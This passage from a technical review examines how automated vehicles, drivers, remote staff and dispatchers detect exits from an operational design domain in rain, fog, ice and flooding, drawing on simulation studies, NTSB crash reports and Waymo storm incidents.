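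D = (v + ta)² / (2μg) + vt + ½at²,

where D is the detectable distance, v the speed, t the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, μ the road friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose t is 1 second, a is 1 m/s² and μ is 0.4. If rain cuts the range from 60 m to 30 m, the safe speed falls from 62 to 40 km/h. The van's usual 50 km/h is then fine at the first range and too fast at the second.

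Rain also reduces the friction between the tyres and the road. Yu and colleagues calculate the friction coefficient as μ = 0.4 + 0.21e^(−1.8d), where d is the depth of the water film, so it falls from 0.61 on a barely wet road towards 0.40. As friction falls over this range, the braking distance from 50 km/h grows from 16 to 25 m. The monitor also estimates the speed at which the tyres would start to float on the water, and it uses whichever speed limit is lower.

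The researchers tested the design only in simulation. According to Subramanian and Büker, the rain rates came from earlier rainfall experiments, not live measurement. The work therefore supports the calculation from rain to speed, but does not show whether a vehicle could measure rain accurately enough to use it.

Driving can get worse even when the vehicle stays within such a speed. In a University of Waterloo thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) ran two learned driving programs in the CARLA simulator, with 100 drives for each combination of task, weather and light. On a straight road, the better program completed all its drives in light rain at noon, 96 per cent in heavy rain at noon and 76 per cent in heavy rain at night. Its average error in the distance to the vehicle ahead was 0.14 m in light rain at noon and 0.53 m in heavy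 rain at night.

Sun then used the results to define an ODD, which covered only conditions where the program broke its safety rules in fewer than 5 per cent of drives and kept its average distance error below 0.2 m. On the straight road, the program met both requirements at noon and sunset in cloud, light or medium rain, and light fog, but in no weather at night. A rain limit without a time of day would therefore have been wrong. The other program did not meet both requirements in any conditions, so it had no ODD.

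### Reading the road surface

A wet or icy road can be dangerous after the sky has cleared. A vehicle can infer poor grip when its wheels slip, but by then it is already on the ice. Subramanian and Büker therefore favour cameras that assess the road surface ahead. Before the vehicle reaches the ice, only its perception is affected and it can still steer and brake normally, but on the ice the brakes it needs for the fallback are affected too.

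Camera methods sort the surface into types such as dry, wet and snowy. Early methods relied on image features that researchers chose by hand, while later ones learn the features from labelled images. The review identifies obstacles including too few images of the rarer surfaces, inconsistent labels, and models that work less well in new places. The shortage of images matters because the rarer surfaces are usually the dangerous ones.

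A newer approach uses vision-language models, which take an image with written instructions and answer in words, to avoid training a separate model for every condition. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from Volkswagen and other organisations, tested such models on 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions ranging from worn lane markings to hail. GPT-4o named the right condition in 40 per cent of the photographs when its instructions were a plain list of the conditions. It was right in 73 per cent when the researchers divided the task among five "experts", one of them for weather, and spelled out the reasoning each should follow.

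On the weather photographs alone, the detection rates were 77 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 72 for GPT-4o, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32 for Molmo. With only 120 photographs, the five-point gap between the first two models amounts to six pictures, which is too few to show which model is better. Newer versions of these models exist and may do better.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73 per cent too low for a monitor working alone in a vehicle, and they are surely right. A monitor with that rate would miss more than one condition in four, even in photographs chosen to show the condition clearly and taken mostly in daylight. They think the models could be used to check a route in advance, when a person can correct the mistakes.

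False alarms are harder to assess, because each photograph had a label only for its main condition. On a second set of photographs, with labels for every sign, marking and similar feature, 18 per cent of GPT-4o's detections were wrong. Gemini found nearly 98 per cent of the features, more than GPT-4o, but 29 per cent of its detections were wrong. Neither error rate covers weather. The test used still photographs of real roads, not a vehicle driving through traffic.

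### Why water depth is hard to judge

Detecting water on the road is easier than measuring its depth. After Waymo's taxis drove into floodwater in Atlanta in May 2026, Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that cars typically have difficulty estimating a puddle's depth precisely, and that water can scatter a lidar's light and briefly confuse the vehicle. A passenger told the broadcaster that her taxi got out of one pool and hit another a few minutes later, without slowing as much as she had expected.

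Water depth is hard to judge partly because sensors view the road at a shallow angle. A camera 2 m above the road views a puddle 50 m away at only 2.3 degrees to the surface. At that angle, still water reflects most light, so the camera records the sky and buildings instead of the road underneath. Most of a lidar pulse also reflects away from the sensor. The missing echoes can show that something unusual is there, but a shallow film and a metre of water can look the same.

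A vehicle that can locate the water's edge could estimate the depth using a map with accurate road heights. Still water is level, so its greatest depth is the height of the road at the water's edge minus the height of the road at its lowest point under the water. On a 5 per cent slope, an error of 1 m in locating the edge changes the estimated depth by 5 cm. That would be accurate enough to keep the vehicle out of a flooded underpass, but not to distinguish 5 cm of water from 10 cm. The method also fails if the water is flowing fast or has washed the road away.

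The van's makers could instead prohibit it from entering any water through which its sensors cannot detect the road. This rule is cautious, but it would stop the van at many harmless puddles, and after heavy rain there may be one at every junction.

### Predicting when perception will fail

Unlike the monitors described so far, which estimate a physical condition, a learned monitor estimates whether the perception software is likely to make a mistake, whatever the cause. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman review this kind of monitoring, which they call "introspection", in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. Such monitoring is attractive because the written weather limit only approximates the point at which perception gets worse. Hodge and colleagues describe fog and similar changes as a "covariate shift", in which the inputs change but the correct answer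 for each input does not. For example, the software should still identify a car in fog as a car, even though the car may look unlike any in the training images.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested five such monitors on recorded images from BDD100K, a public set of driving pictures. They ran a standard object detector, noted where it missed objects, and trained the monitors to predict those misses from weather, scene, time of day and image measures such as brightness and contrast. Their own monitor uses fuzzy rules, in which an image can partly belong to a group such as "overcast city street by day". It found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection, including clear city streets at night with dark, low-contrast images. Snowy city streets by day counted as reliable, so bad weather was a poor guide to where this detector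 failed.

The researchers next tested whether the monitors could catch dangerous mistakes, which they defined as missing a stopped car ahead. They used only the roughly 2,300 images inside the ODD they had derived from the groups. The table shows the scores converted into rates.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% | 0.4% |
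| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% | 0.6% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but only by raising an alarm on more than three-quarters of all images, which would make the vehicle useless. The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered but caught none of them. Salvi and colleagues argue that it had little left to improve because the detector was already working in suitable conditions. They also conclude that it can reduce the remaining hazard, but it did not do so in this test. Two of its rivals did no better than random guessing. The test included only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

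The monitors' task was also easier in the experiment than it would be on the road, because people had labelled the weather in the pictures, while a vehicle would have to estimate it. The researchers assumed that a separate monitor would detect exits from the ODD, so a learned monitor of this kind can supplement the weather check but cannot replace it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its detection and false-alarm rates are good. Suppose 1 per cent of driving minutes lie outside the ODD, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. Over 10,000 minutes, it produces the following results.

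| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the ODD | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are right, or about 32 per cent. In general, the share of correct alarms is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of time outside the ODD, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. False alarms dominate because the van spends so much more time inside its ODD than outside it. In a 16-hour working day, the van would have about 19 of them. If it pulled over each time, its owner would soon want the monitor switched off.

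Subramanian and Büker describe a simulated monitor for laser-based positioning that shows the same pattern. It was always right when it classified the vehicle as inside its ODD, but only 23.54 per cent of its "outside" classifications were correct. The monitor missed no exits, which is a good result for safety alone, but a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would make more than three needless stops for each justified one.

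Requiring a second alarm makes false alarms much rarer if the two readings are independent. Both readings detect a real exit 90.25 per cent of the time (0.95²), and both give a false alarm 0.04 per cent of the time when no exit has occurred (0.02²). Over the 10,000 minutes, this leaves about 90 correct alarms and 4 false ones, so nearly 96 per cent are correct. But missed exits rise from 5 to about 10 in every 100.

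However, readings from the same sensor are rarely independent. If a wet lens caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause the second. If half of all false alarms recur in this way, about 99 remain after the second check, and only 48 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. A second reading from a different kind of sensor is therefore more useful than several from the same one.

Waiting ten seconds for the second reading makes little difference if rain is building up over several minutes, but a van 100 m from a flooded dip reaches the water in about seven seconds at 50 km/h. The perception failures that Salvi and colleagues studied happen even faster. In their example, the vehicle loses track of a stopped car after nine missed images in a row, and five more lead to a crash, which takes 1.4 seconds in total at ten images a second. The van can shorten the distance it travels during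 the wait by slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only at the second. At 30 km/h it covers 83 m in ten seconds, compared with 139 m at 50 km/h.

A weather report can increase confidence in an alarm without any waiting. If a storm forecast raises the share of coming minutes expected to fall outside the ODD from 1 to 20 per cent, a single alarm from the same monitor is right 92 per cent of the time. The monitor could therefore act on one alarm when storms are forecast and wait for confirmation only in dry weather. Sun similarly suggests encoding the ODD as a table of probabilities, because a fixed boundary that ignores how likely each condition is could produce more false alarms.

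### Estimating where the exit will occur

Some designs estimate where on the route conditions will exceed the vehicle's limits. *Method and System for Estimation of an Operational Design Domain Boundary* (2023), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, describes a two-stage design. The vehicle first uses fixed features of the route to estimate where it will leave its ODD. It then obtains data from vehicles further along the route, checks whether conditions there fall within its ODD, and calculates a second exit point, which it uses to control the driving feature.

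Suppose a vehicle 3 km ahead of the van measures 30 mm of rain an hour. At 50 km/h, the van will reach the rain in 3 minutes 36 seconds if the storm stays still, or in 2 minutes 15 seconds if the storm is moving towards it at 30 km/h. Either time may be enough to turn off or park, and is far longer than the few seconds the van has once its own sensors detect the rain. However, a patent application is not evidence that the method works. The method also depends on a suitable vehicle being ahead, so the first van into the storm gets no warning from the others.

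A vehicle can also use the history of a place. Subramanian and Büker describe a design from 2017 that records where a vehicle has breached its safety conditions. After enough breaches in one area, the system changes how the vehicle drives there, for instance by reducing its speed. The same method would suit an underpass that floods repeatedly, but it would start to work only after several dangerous events. A fleet operator would do better to get a list of such places from the city's drainage department.

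### When the monitor's own sensors fail

The main objection to relying on onboard monitoring is that a monitor using the same cameras and lidar as the driving software may fail at the same time as that software. Heavy rain could prevent the camera from detecting a stopped car and also prevent the monitor from detecting that the camera is impaired.

Some sensor failures are easy to detect. A lens covered in ice produces an obviously bad image, and a rainstorm produces a noticeable cloud of lidar echoes. A gradual loss of range is harder to detect, because an empty road and a road full of undetected cars can produce the same data. To detect it, the vehicle needs to check for objects that should be there. If the lidar normally detects a mapped sign at 120 m but today detects it only at 40 m, its range has dropped. One of Sun's monitors uses a related check, comparing the lane markings and landmarks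 that the sensors detect with those on the map. Sun tested it in simulation and on data from real operation. However, a map check needs landmarks and an accurate position, and an open stretch of road may offer neither.

The usual reply to the objection is to add sensors that fail for different reasons, such as radar, a rain gauge or a thermometer for ice. This helps less when the sensors share a cause of failure. If two sensors each miss 5 per cent of exits independently, both miss the same exit only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if 3 of those 5 percentage points come from downpours that defeat both sensors, both still miss about 3 per cent of exits, and a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help. Reacting whenever either sensor raises an alarm also nearly doubles the false alarms, so in the earlier example only about 20 per cent of alarms would be correct. The designer can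 use the second sensor to reduce either missed exits or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other.

Outside data works better for weather, because rain on the van cannot blur a reading from a weather station or from a vehicle still in dry conditions. But a station 5 km away may be dry while the van is in a cloudburst, and a ten-minute-old report may describe weather that has moved on. The storm may also cut the van's data connection. The monitor should therefore treat a missing report as unknown weather, not good weather, and lower the speed or the rain limit until a new report arrives.

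## What drivers, remote staff and dispatchers can recognise

A person can see a downpour without knowing that the vehicle has left its ODD. To recognise the exit, they must notice the rain, know the limit, and judge whether the rain has exceeded it. The delivery van's limit of 10 mm an hour is 1 mm of water every six minutes, which nobody can measure by looking at a windscreen. Most people can tell drizzle from a cloudburst, but probably few could tell 8 mm an hour from 12, especially as rain looks heavier the faster they drive into it.

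Some limits are easier for people to recognise. If an ODD requires 100 m of visibility and the road has marker posts every 50 m, a driver can estimate visibility by counting the posts in view. But the driver still has to know the limit and be looking at the road.

### The Level 2 driver

A Level 2 driver can see the road, the sky and the other traffic, hear the rain and feel the steering, and so has more information about the conditions than anyone else. But the driver often doesn't know where the limits of the operational design domain are.

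Manufacturers usually describe the operational design domain in the owner's manual. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, examined one such manual after a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists the conditions that Tesla had published for its Level 2 system, Autopilot. Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, and not for bad weather "with poor visibility". The list gives no distance for poor visibility, so even a driver who had memorised it would have had to guess the limit.

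The weather at Delray Beach was clear and the road was dry. The car was outside its ODD because the road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. A lorry pulled out of one of them, and the car drove under its trailer at 69 mph without braking. The driver passed these junctions every day on his way to work. The software let him switch Autopilot on there because it checked for adequate lane markings, not for the type of road. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and named Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing factor. After a similar crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had found that Autopilot's design allowed the driver to use it in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance.

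Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where conditions are acceptable. It told the NTSB that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. The NTSB answered that Level 2 systems can already identify the type of road and compare it with their ODD. That is a good answer for roads, but Tesla's argument is stronger for weather, since a car without a rain gauge may have no better detector than its driver. But a manufacturer that relies on the driver to detect bad weather has to tell the driver how bad the weather can get before the system should not be used.

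Ford later designed its Level 2 system, BlueCruise, to allow hands-free driving only on roads that Ford has approved. The NTSB, which examined two BlueCruise crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), praised this limit because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel, which drivers can use on most roads with suitable lane markings.

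The NTSB cites a 2024 study of Level 2 car owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The share of owners who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across the three manufacturers studied. Owners who felt more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. These figures measure confidence, not knowledge of rain or visibility limits, but someone who thinks the car drives itself has little reason to look up those limits.

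Teaching drivers the SAE levels would not show them the limits of their car's automation. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, argue that the levels have limited practical value for drivers, who need to understand those limits and their own responsibilities at each moment. Drivers who know that their car is at Level 2 know that they have to watch the road, but not how much fog the car can cope with.

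Experience with a system can lead drivers to overestimate it. The NTSB describes how drivers revise their idea of a system as they use it, and learn to trust it in situations where it has never needed their help. A driver whose car has steered through ten showers without trouble learns to trust it in rain, but those drives show only that the system can handle rain as heavy as in those showers. The NTSB also writes that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the BlueCruise crashes or in the Level 2 crashes it investigated earlier. Better manuals would not have prevented those crashes, because the drivers were not attending to the road.

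### When the automation gives no alarm

A driver may still avert the danger if the system exceeds a limit without warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested how often drivers do so when a Level 2 system misses a hazard. Forty-eight drivers, aged 23 to 42, followed a city route in a moving simulator, half in daylight and half at night. The simulated system was set to fail six times for each driver, without a warning or a request to take over. In one failure a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and in another the car drove towards roadworks. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

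The results cover 218 events, fewer than the 288 expected if all 48 drivers had met every planned event. Drivers failed to take over in 32 of them, or about 15 per cent. In the researchers' model, which adjusts for the other factors, the odds of taking over at night were about one-fifteenth of the odds by day, with a plausible range of about one-sixth to one-fortieth. The odds of taking over were about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. The researchers call these regressions exploratory.

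Ordinary drivers would probably do worse than the 15 per cent rate suggests. Everyone in the experiment had practised on one silent failure beforehand, so they knew the system could miss things. Someone who has commuted for months without a failure would have less reason to expect one. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently.

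The experiment did not include rain, fog or ice. Heavy rain reduces what a driver can see, as darkness does, so it may well make silent failures harder to catch too. An exit caused by weather should also be harder to recognise than a pedestrian stepping into the road, because fog can thicken for ten minutes without any moment that stands out.

Wang and colleagues also compared displays projected onto the road ahead. One group saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness. Showing the planned path, with or without boxes, raised their trust but did not clearly raise their awareness. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but the analysis suggests it may help indirectly by raising their awareness.

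Trusting the system more may not help drivers when it is about to fail. A better weather display might give them the number they lack by showing the measured rain rate next to the limit, for example "8 of 10 mm". The display would be useless if the sensor were wrong, so drivers would still have to look outside.

Drivers' own ratings of how much control they have are also weak evidence that they could intervene. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), another simulator study of partial automation, warns that drivers may report feeling in control even when they can do little to affect what happens.

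### Attention during automated driving

The Williston crash suggests how little a driver may do on a longer automated drive. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. This is only a rough sign of attention, because drivers can rest their hands on the wheel without turning it, or watch the road with their hands off the wheel.

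Eye-tracking cameras give a more direct measure. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. According to the 2026 NTSB report, the Ford's driver divided their gaze in the last five seconds before the crash as follows.

| Where the driver looked | Time |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
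| Infotainment screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second in total. Each glance was too short to recognise the Honda as a hazard but long enough to restart the timer that would have warned him. The car had alerted him twice in the previous half-minute, and over the last 30 seconds he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, expects cars with its top ratings to detect 10 seconds of looking away within any 30-second period, and to restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. A monitor built to that standard should have detected this pattern.

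Even a good eye tracker measures only where the eyes point. After another fatal crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, investigators held a phone on top of the steering wheel of a similar Ford, and the car classified a person looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB found that alcohol, probable phone use and overreliance on the automation contributed to the crash. Gaze monitors also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking ahead has realised that visibility has dropped below the limit.

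The NTSB writes that decades of research in several industries show that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. It ruled out weather as a factor in both crashes, and they happened on roads where Ford allowed hands-free driving, so they are evidence about drivers' attention, not about their ability to recognise an ODD exit. Some bad weather could even help drivers pay attention, because drumming rain and fast wipers are hard to ignore, but fog makes no sound and ice often gives no sign until the car slides.

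### The Level 3 user

Findings about Level 2 drivers do not carry over directly to fallback-ready users, who may be reading when the weather changes and need not know the ODD limit. But if Level 2 drivers often fail to watch the road when they are supposed to, it would be unwise to rely on fallback-ready users, who are allowed to look away, to notice the change.

A user who does look up and sees a storm has a good reason to do nothing, namely that the ADS has not asked for help. Suppose one storm in five that looks this bad is beyond the limit, and the ODD monitor has the same error rates as the van's (95 per cent of exits detected, 2 per cent false alarms). If the monitor stays silent, the chance that the vehicle is outside its ODD is

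0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.013,

so silence cuts the risk from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. Trusting the silence is reasonable if the monitor is that good. If it detects only half of exits in storms, the risk is 11 per cent, nearly nine times as high, and the user has no way to tell the two monitors apart from the passenger compartment. Users would need to know how often the monitor misses exits in bad weather, which is a more difficult thing to explain than a rain limit.

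When a takeover request comes, the user has to understand it. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) describes a typical simulator setup, in which a sound and a visual message prompt the driver to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A driver can press the button without knowing what is wrong. Understanding the request matters most when it comes early. If the ADS receives data about a cloudburst 3 km ahead and requests a handover while the road is still dry and sunny, the user may take the request for a false alarm. A message that gave the reason, such as "heavy rain in three minutes", would help.

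### Remote staff

Remote staff see the road through the vehicle's cameras. In remote assistance, they give advice or permission while the vehicle does the driving, whereas in remote driving they steer and brake from a distance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) separates the two by how the person and the vehicle interact, so a steering wheel in the control room does not by itself make the work remote driving. The paper's framework also includes reactive versions of both.

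Whether the person watches all the time or only when the vehicle alerts them matters more for detecting an ODD exit. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described the second arrangement, in which the vehicle drives and sends data while the operator waits. When a notification arrives, the operator checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle and only then assesses the scene.

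Companies with large fleets have an obvious reason not to have remote staff watch every vehicle all the time. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites one company's assurance to lawmakers that its remote staff advise only on request and do not "control, steer, or drive" the vehicles. It also mentions a team of 70 on duty at any time. If 70 people had to watch 3,000 vehicles continuously, each would have about 43 video feeds and would find it far harder to stay vigilant than a driver with one windscreen.

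Someone who waits for the vehicle to call for help cannot catch an exit from the operational design domain that the vehicle misses, or correct a bad decision if the vehicle does not call. In the event behind Waymo's 2026 flood recall, an empty driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Waymo does not mention any request for remote help. A person watching the camera image might have told the taxi to stop.

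Remote staff are better placed to check alarms. Only about a third of the alarms from the van's example monitor were correct. A person who connects to the van can often tell a dirty lens from a downpour by comparing images from several cameras.

It is less certain how well remote staff can judge the weather on a screen. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) lists heavy rain among the causes of the perception problems that make vehicles need remote help. It also reports that remote drivers find it hard to judge speed, acceleration, road gradient and depth, and that they lack sound and the feel of the pedals. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) adds delay and poor video quality to these difficulties.

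Video delay matters little when remote staff are judging the weather. If the video is 0.3 seconds late, a vehicle at 50 km/h is 4 m further on than it appears. That is serious for someone steering around a pool of water, but it doesn't affect a judgement about whether it is raining too hard. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) argues that delay affects remote assistance less than remote driving because the vehicle keeps control of its own speed and brakes. It also cites research suggesting that a remote driver can safely take over only below about 10 mph or once the vehicle has pulled over. A person or an automated system has therefore already recognised the problem before the remote driver takes over.

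Video quality matters more. Compression removes faint detail, including much of what makes fog, drizzle and the sheen of a wet road visible. A camera that adjusts its exposure can make dusk look like afternoon. A narrow view may leave out the black cloud to one side, or the cars turning round in the next street. The missing sense of touch is probably the greatest loss when judging the road surface. A driver in the car can feel the steering go light on ice, but on a screen black ice looks like wet tarmac. Gradient is also hard to judge on video, which makes a flooded dip harder to assess. These points are inferred from known limits of video, not from measurements of how often remote staff misjudge weather.

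Hans and colleagues studied remote drivers on real roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024, using cars operated by the remote-driving company Vay. The drivers' control of the car improved with experience up to about 600 km, and training specific to the ODD worked better than other training. But the researchers excluded all driving outside the ODD, so the study cannot show whether a remote driver would recognise that the car had left it. Two of the three researchers worked for Vay. Hans and colleagues also point out that the ODD of a remotely driven car has to allow for what the remote driver can manage. For example, a rain limit that suits someone driving from inside the car may be too high when the same person drives remotely.

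Remote staff can look beyond the vehicle, which gives them an advantage over the people in it. With a rain radar, a list of underpasses that flood and the cameras of other vehicles, a remote worker could know that the next street is flooded before a van turns into it. But if the worker is only on call, they may have no reason to look at that van.

### The dispatcher

A dispatcher sees forecasts, weather reports and the positions of the whole fleet, but usually not the street. Dispatchers also need to know more about the ODD than anyone else. While a driver needs to know the limits of one car, a dispatcher may need to know the limits of several vehicle types, the load of each lorry on a windy day, and where water collects on each route.

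Those limits can change within a day. On 20 April, the same day as the flooded taxi incident, Waymo changed the approved operating conditions for its vehicles through weather-related controls and map changes. A dispatcher using the previous day's list would have approved trips that the company no longer allowed.

Forecasts rarely use the same units as the limit. If 15 mm of rain is due between noon and three o'clock, the average is 5 mm an hour, half the van's limit, but if it all falls in half an hour, the rate is 30 mm an hour, three times the limit. A dispatcher can therefore see the storm in the forecast a day ahead and still not know whether it will take the van outside its ODD.

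This may be what happened in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo's app announced a pause at about 11 a.m. That morning, one taxi had blocked traffic at a flooded junction on Oak Street and another stood disabled at a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), a registry of incidents. If so, the company had noticed the weather but still had taxis on streets that flooded. The forecast may not have shown which streets would flood, or Waymo may have set its threshold for a pause too high, but the public accounts do not establish which.

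The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that five days later Waymo acted earlier, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before storms that forecasters expected to bring heavy rain and flooding. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the city had been talking to Waymo about the storms for several days. City staff know about high tides, drains and emergency routes, which a weather forecast does not cover. Waymo said it paused partly to keep roads clear for emergency crews, so the pause does not show how much rain takes its vehicles outside their ODD.

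Dispatchers can also learn about road conditions from the fleet. If water stops two taxis in one morning, that is a better sign of flooding than a forecast, provided that someone connects the two reports. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) quotes the app's message that service would resume when road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear, which requires Waymo's staff to judge both.

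Little published guidance covers the dispatcher's role. Krum, Mabry and colleagues (2024), in *Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles*, conclude that automated lorries need people to assure their operation through work such as inspection, monitoring and road assessment. Neither weather nor dispatch is among the eight main topics of their guidance.

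### Dividing the work between people and machines

One argument for keeping a human responsible for noticing when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain is that people use context well. Just before the San Antonio crash, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and avoided the stationary Honda. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers. Both recognised a danger that the Fords and their drivers did not respond to. People can also interpret signs that no specification lists, such as a shopkeeper piling sandbags in a doorway or a line of cars turning back.

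*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers, blocking one of the few passable lanes and holding up the traffic behind it. A human driver might have watched other cars get through and followed them. But stopping is also easy to defend, because spouting water can lift a manhole cover and hide the open hole, and people who follow the car in front into floodwater are sometimes wrong about the depth.

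People who favour machine monitoring can cite the 25 seconds in Williston and the one second in San Antonio. An onboard monitor checks rain and fog against a stored numerical limit, in the same way in the third hour as in the first minute. But it checks only what its designers built it to check, and it may fail in the same rain that obscures the cameras' view.

The two sides disagree mainly about who is watching, and less about abilities. An attentive person would be a valuable second detector, but the Level 2 evidence shows that attention is unreliable, a Level 3 user is allowed to look away, and remote staff often see nothing until the vehicle alerts them. A manufacturer should therefore make the vehicle enforce every limit it can measure, and treat human detection as an addition. People are most useful in conditions the specification doesn't cover, so they need the authority to stop a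 vehicle on suspicion, without having to prove that it has passed a limit.

The table below compares an attentive person in the vehicle with onboard systems. "Measured" means a test or a recorded event supports the judgement, and "reasoned" means the judgement follows from how the sensor or the task works. Every judgement in the last column is reasoned.

| Condition | Attentive person | Onboard system | Better placed |
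|---|---|---|---|
| Map edge | Poor, as nothing on the road marks it (reasoned) | Good, by comparing position with a stored boundary (reasoned) | System |
| Wind | Feels strong gusts, but lorry drivers in New Brunswick did not feel a 22 km/h wind (measured, one small trial) | An anemometer gives a figure, but only when the gust arrives (reasoned) | System, with a forecast |
| Fog | Can judge visibility against known distances (reasoned) | A monitor with no fog data could not detect added fog (measured, on runway images) | Person, if told the limit |
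| Heavy rain | Notices it at once but cannot put a rate on it (reasoned) | A rain sensor gives a rate (reasoned); image models named the weather in 32 to 77 per cent of photographs (measured, all weather types) | System with a rain sensor |
| Ice | Can suspect it from frost or a cold bridge, but often cannot see it (reasoned) | A thermometer warns of cold, while wheel slip comes too late (reasoned) | Neither |
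| Standing water | Uses kerbs and other cars as clues, but judges depth poorly (reasoned) | Waymo's taxi detected the water but only slowed (measured, one event reported by the company) | Person, for deciding to stop |

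## When the weather changes faster than the warning

A driver or an ODD monitor can recognise bad weather correctly and still be too late. What counts is whether the first usable warning gives enough lead time. A vehicle can get out of the weather safely only if

lead time > time to confirm the change + time to decide + time to reach a safe place or complete a handover.

A forecast of storms somewhere in Texas this afternoon is a warning, but a lorry can't use it to decide which exit to take.

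### How far ahead a lorry needs to know

Suppose a driverless lorry is travelling along a motorway at 29 m/s (65 mph) while a storm front moves towards it at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 44 m every second, so if the lorry first detects the front 2 km ahead, they meet in about 45 seconds. The next exit with a safe place to park is 6 km away, which takes about 207 seconds to reach. The lorry would therefore drive 1.3 km in good weather and the remaining 4.7 km in conditions it was not designed for, unless it stopped somewhere less safe.

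To reach the exit first, the lorry must know about the front while it is still 9.1 km away (44 × 207 m). Onboard sensors cannot provide that. A lidar that picked up the edge of the rain at 300 m would give less than seven seconds. In general, the required distance is

D = s(1 + u/v),

where s is the distance to the safe place, v the vehicle's speed and u the speed at which the weather approaches. The spacing of the exits therefore matters as much as the quality of the sensors. With a safe place 2 km ahead, the lorry would need to know about the front at only 3 km.

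By the same formula, slowing down makes it harder to reach the exit in time. At 20 m/s, the lorry would need a warning while the front is still 10.5 km away, because the storm has longer to approach while the lorry covers the same 6 km. Slowing down is still sensible once the storm is certain to catch the lorry, since a crash at 20 m/s does less damage and the lorry needs less room to stop.

When the next exit is far ahead, the monitor can take time to confirm a warning without delaying the lorry, which is driving towards the exit anyway. But if the warning arrives 200 m before the exit, the lorry passes the exit in seven seconds. If the monitor waits ten seconds for a second reading, the lorry misses the nearest safe place and may have to drive another 6 km to the next. A designer could therefore let the monitor act on weaker evidence just before an exit than just after one.

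A handover has to fit into the same interval. A person who needs ten seconds to take over from the ADS would have control 35 seconds before the front arrived, but would still be driving toward it.

### Weather reports that are out of date

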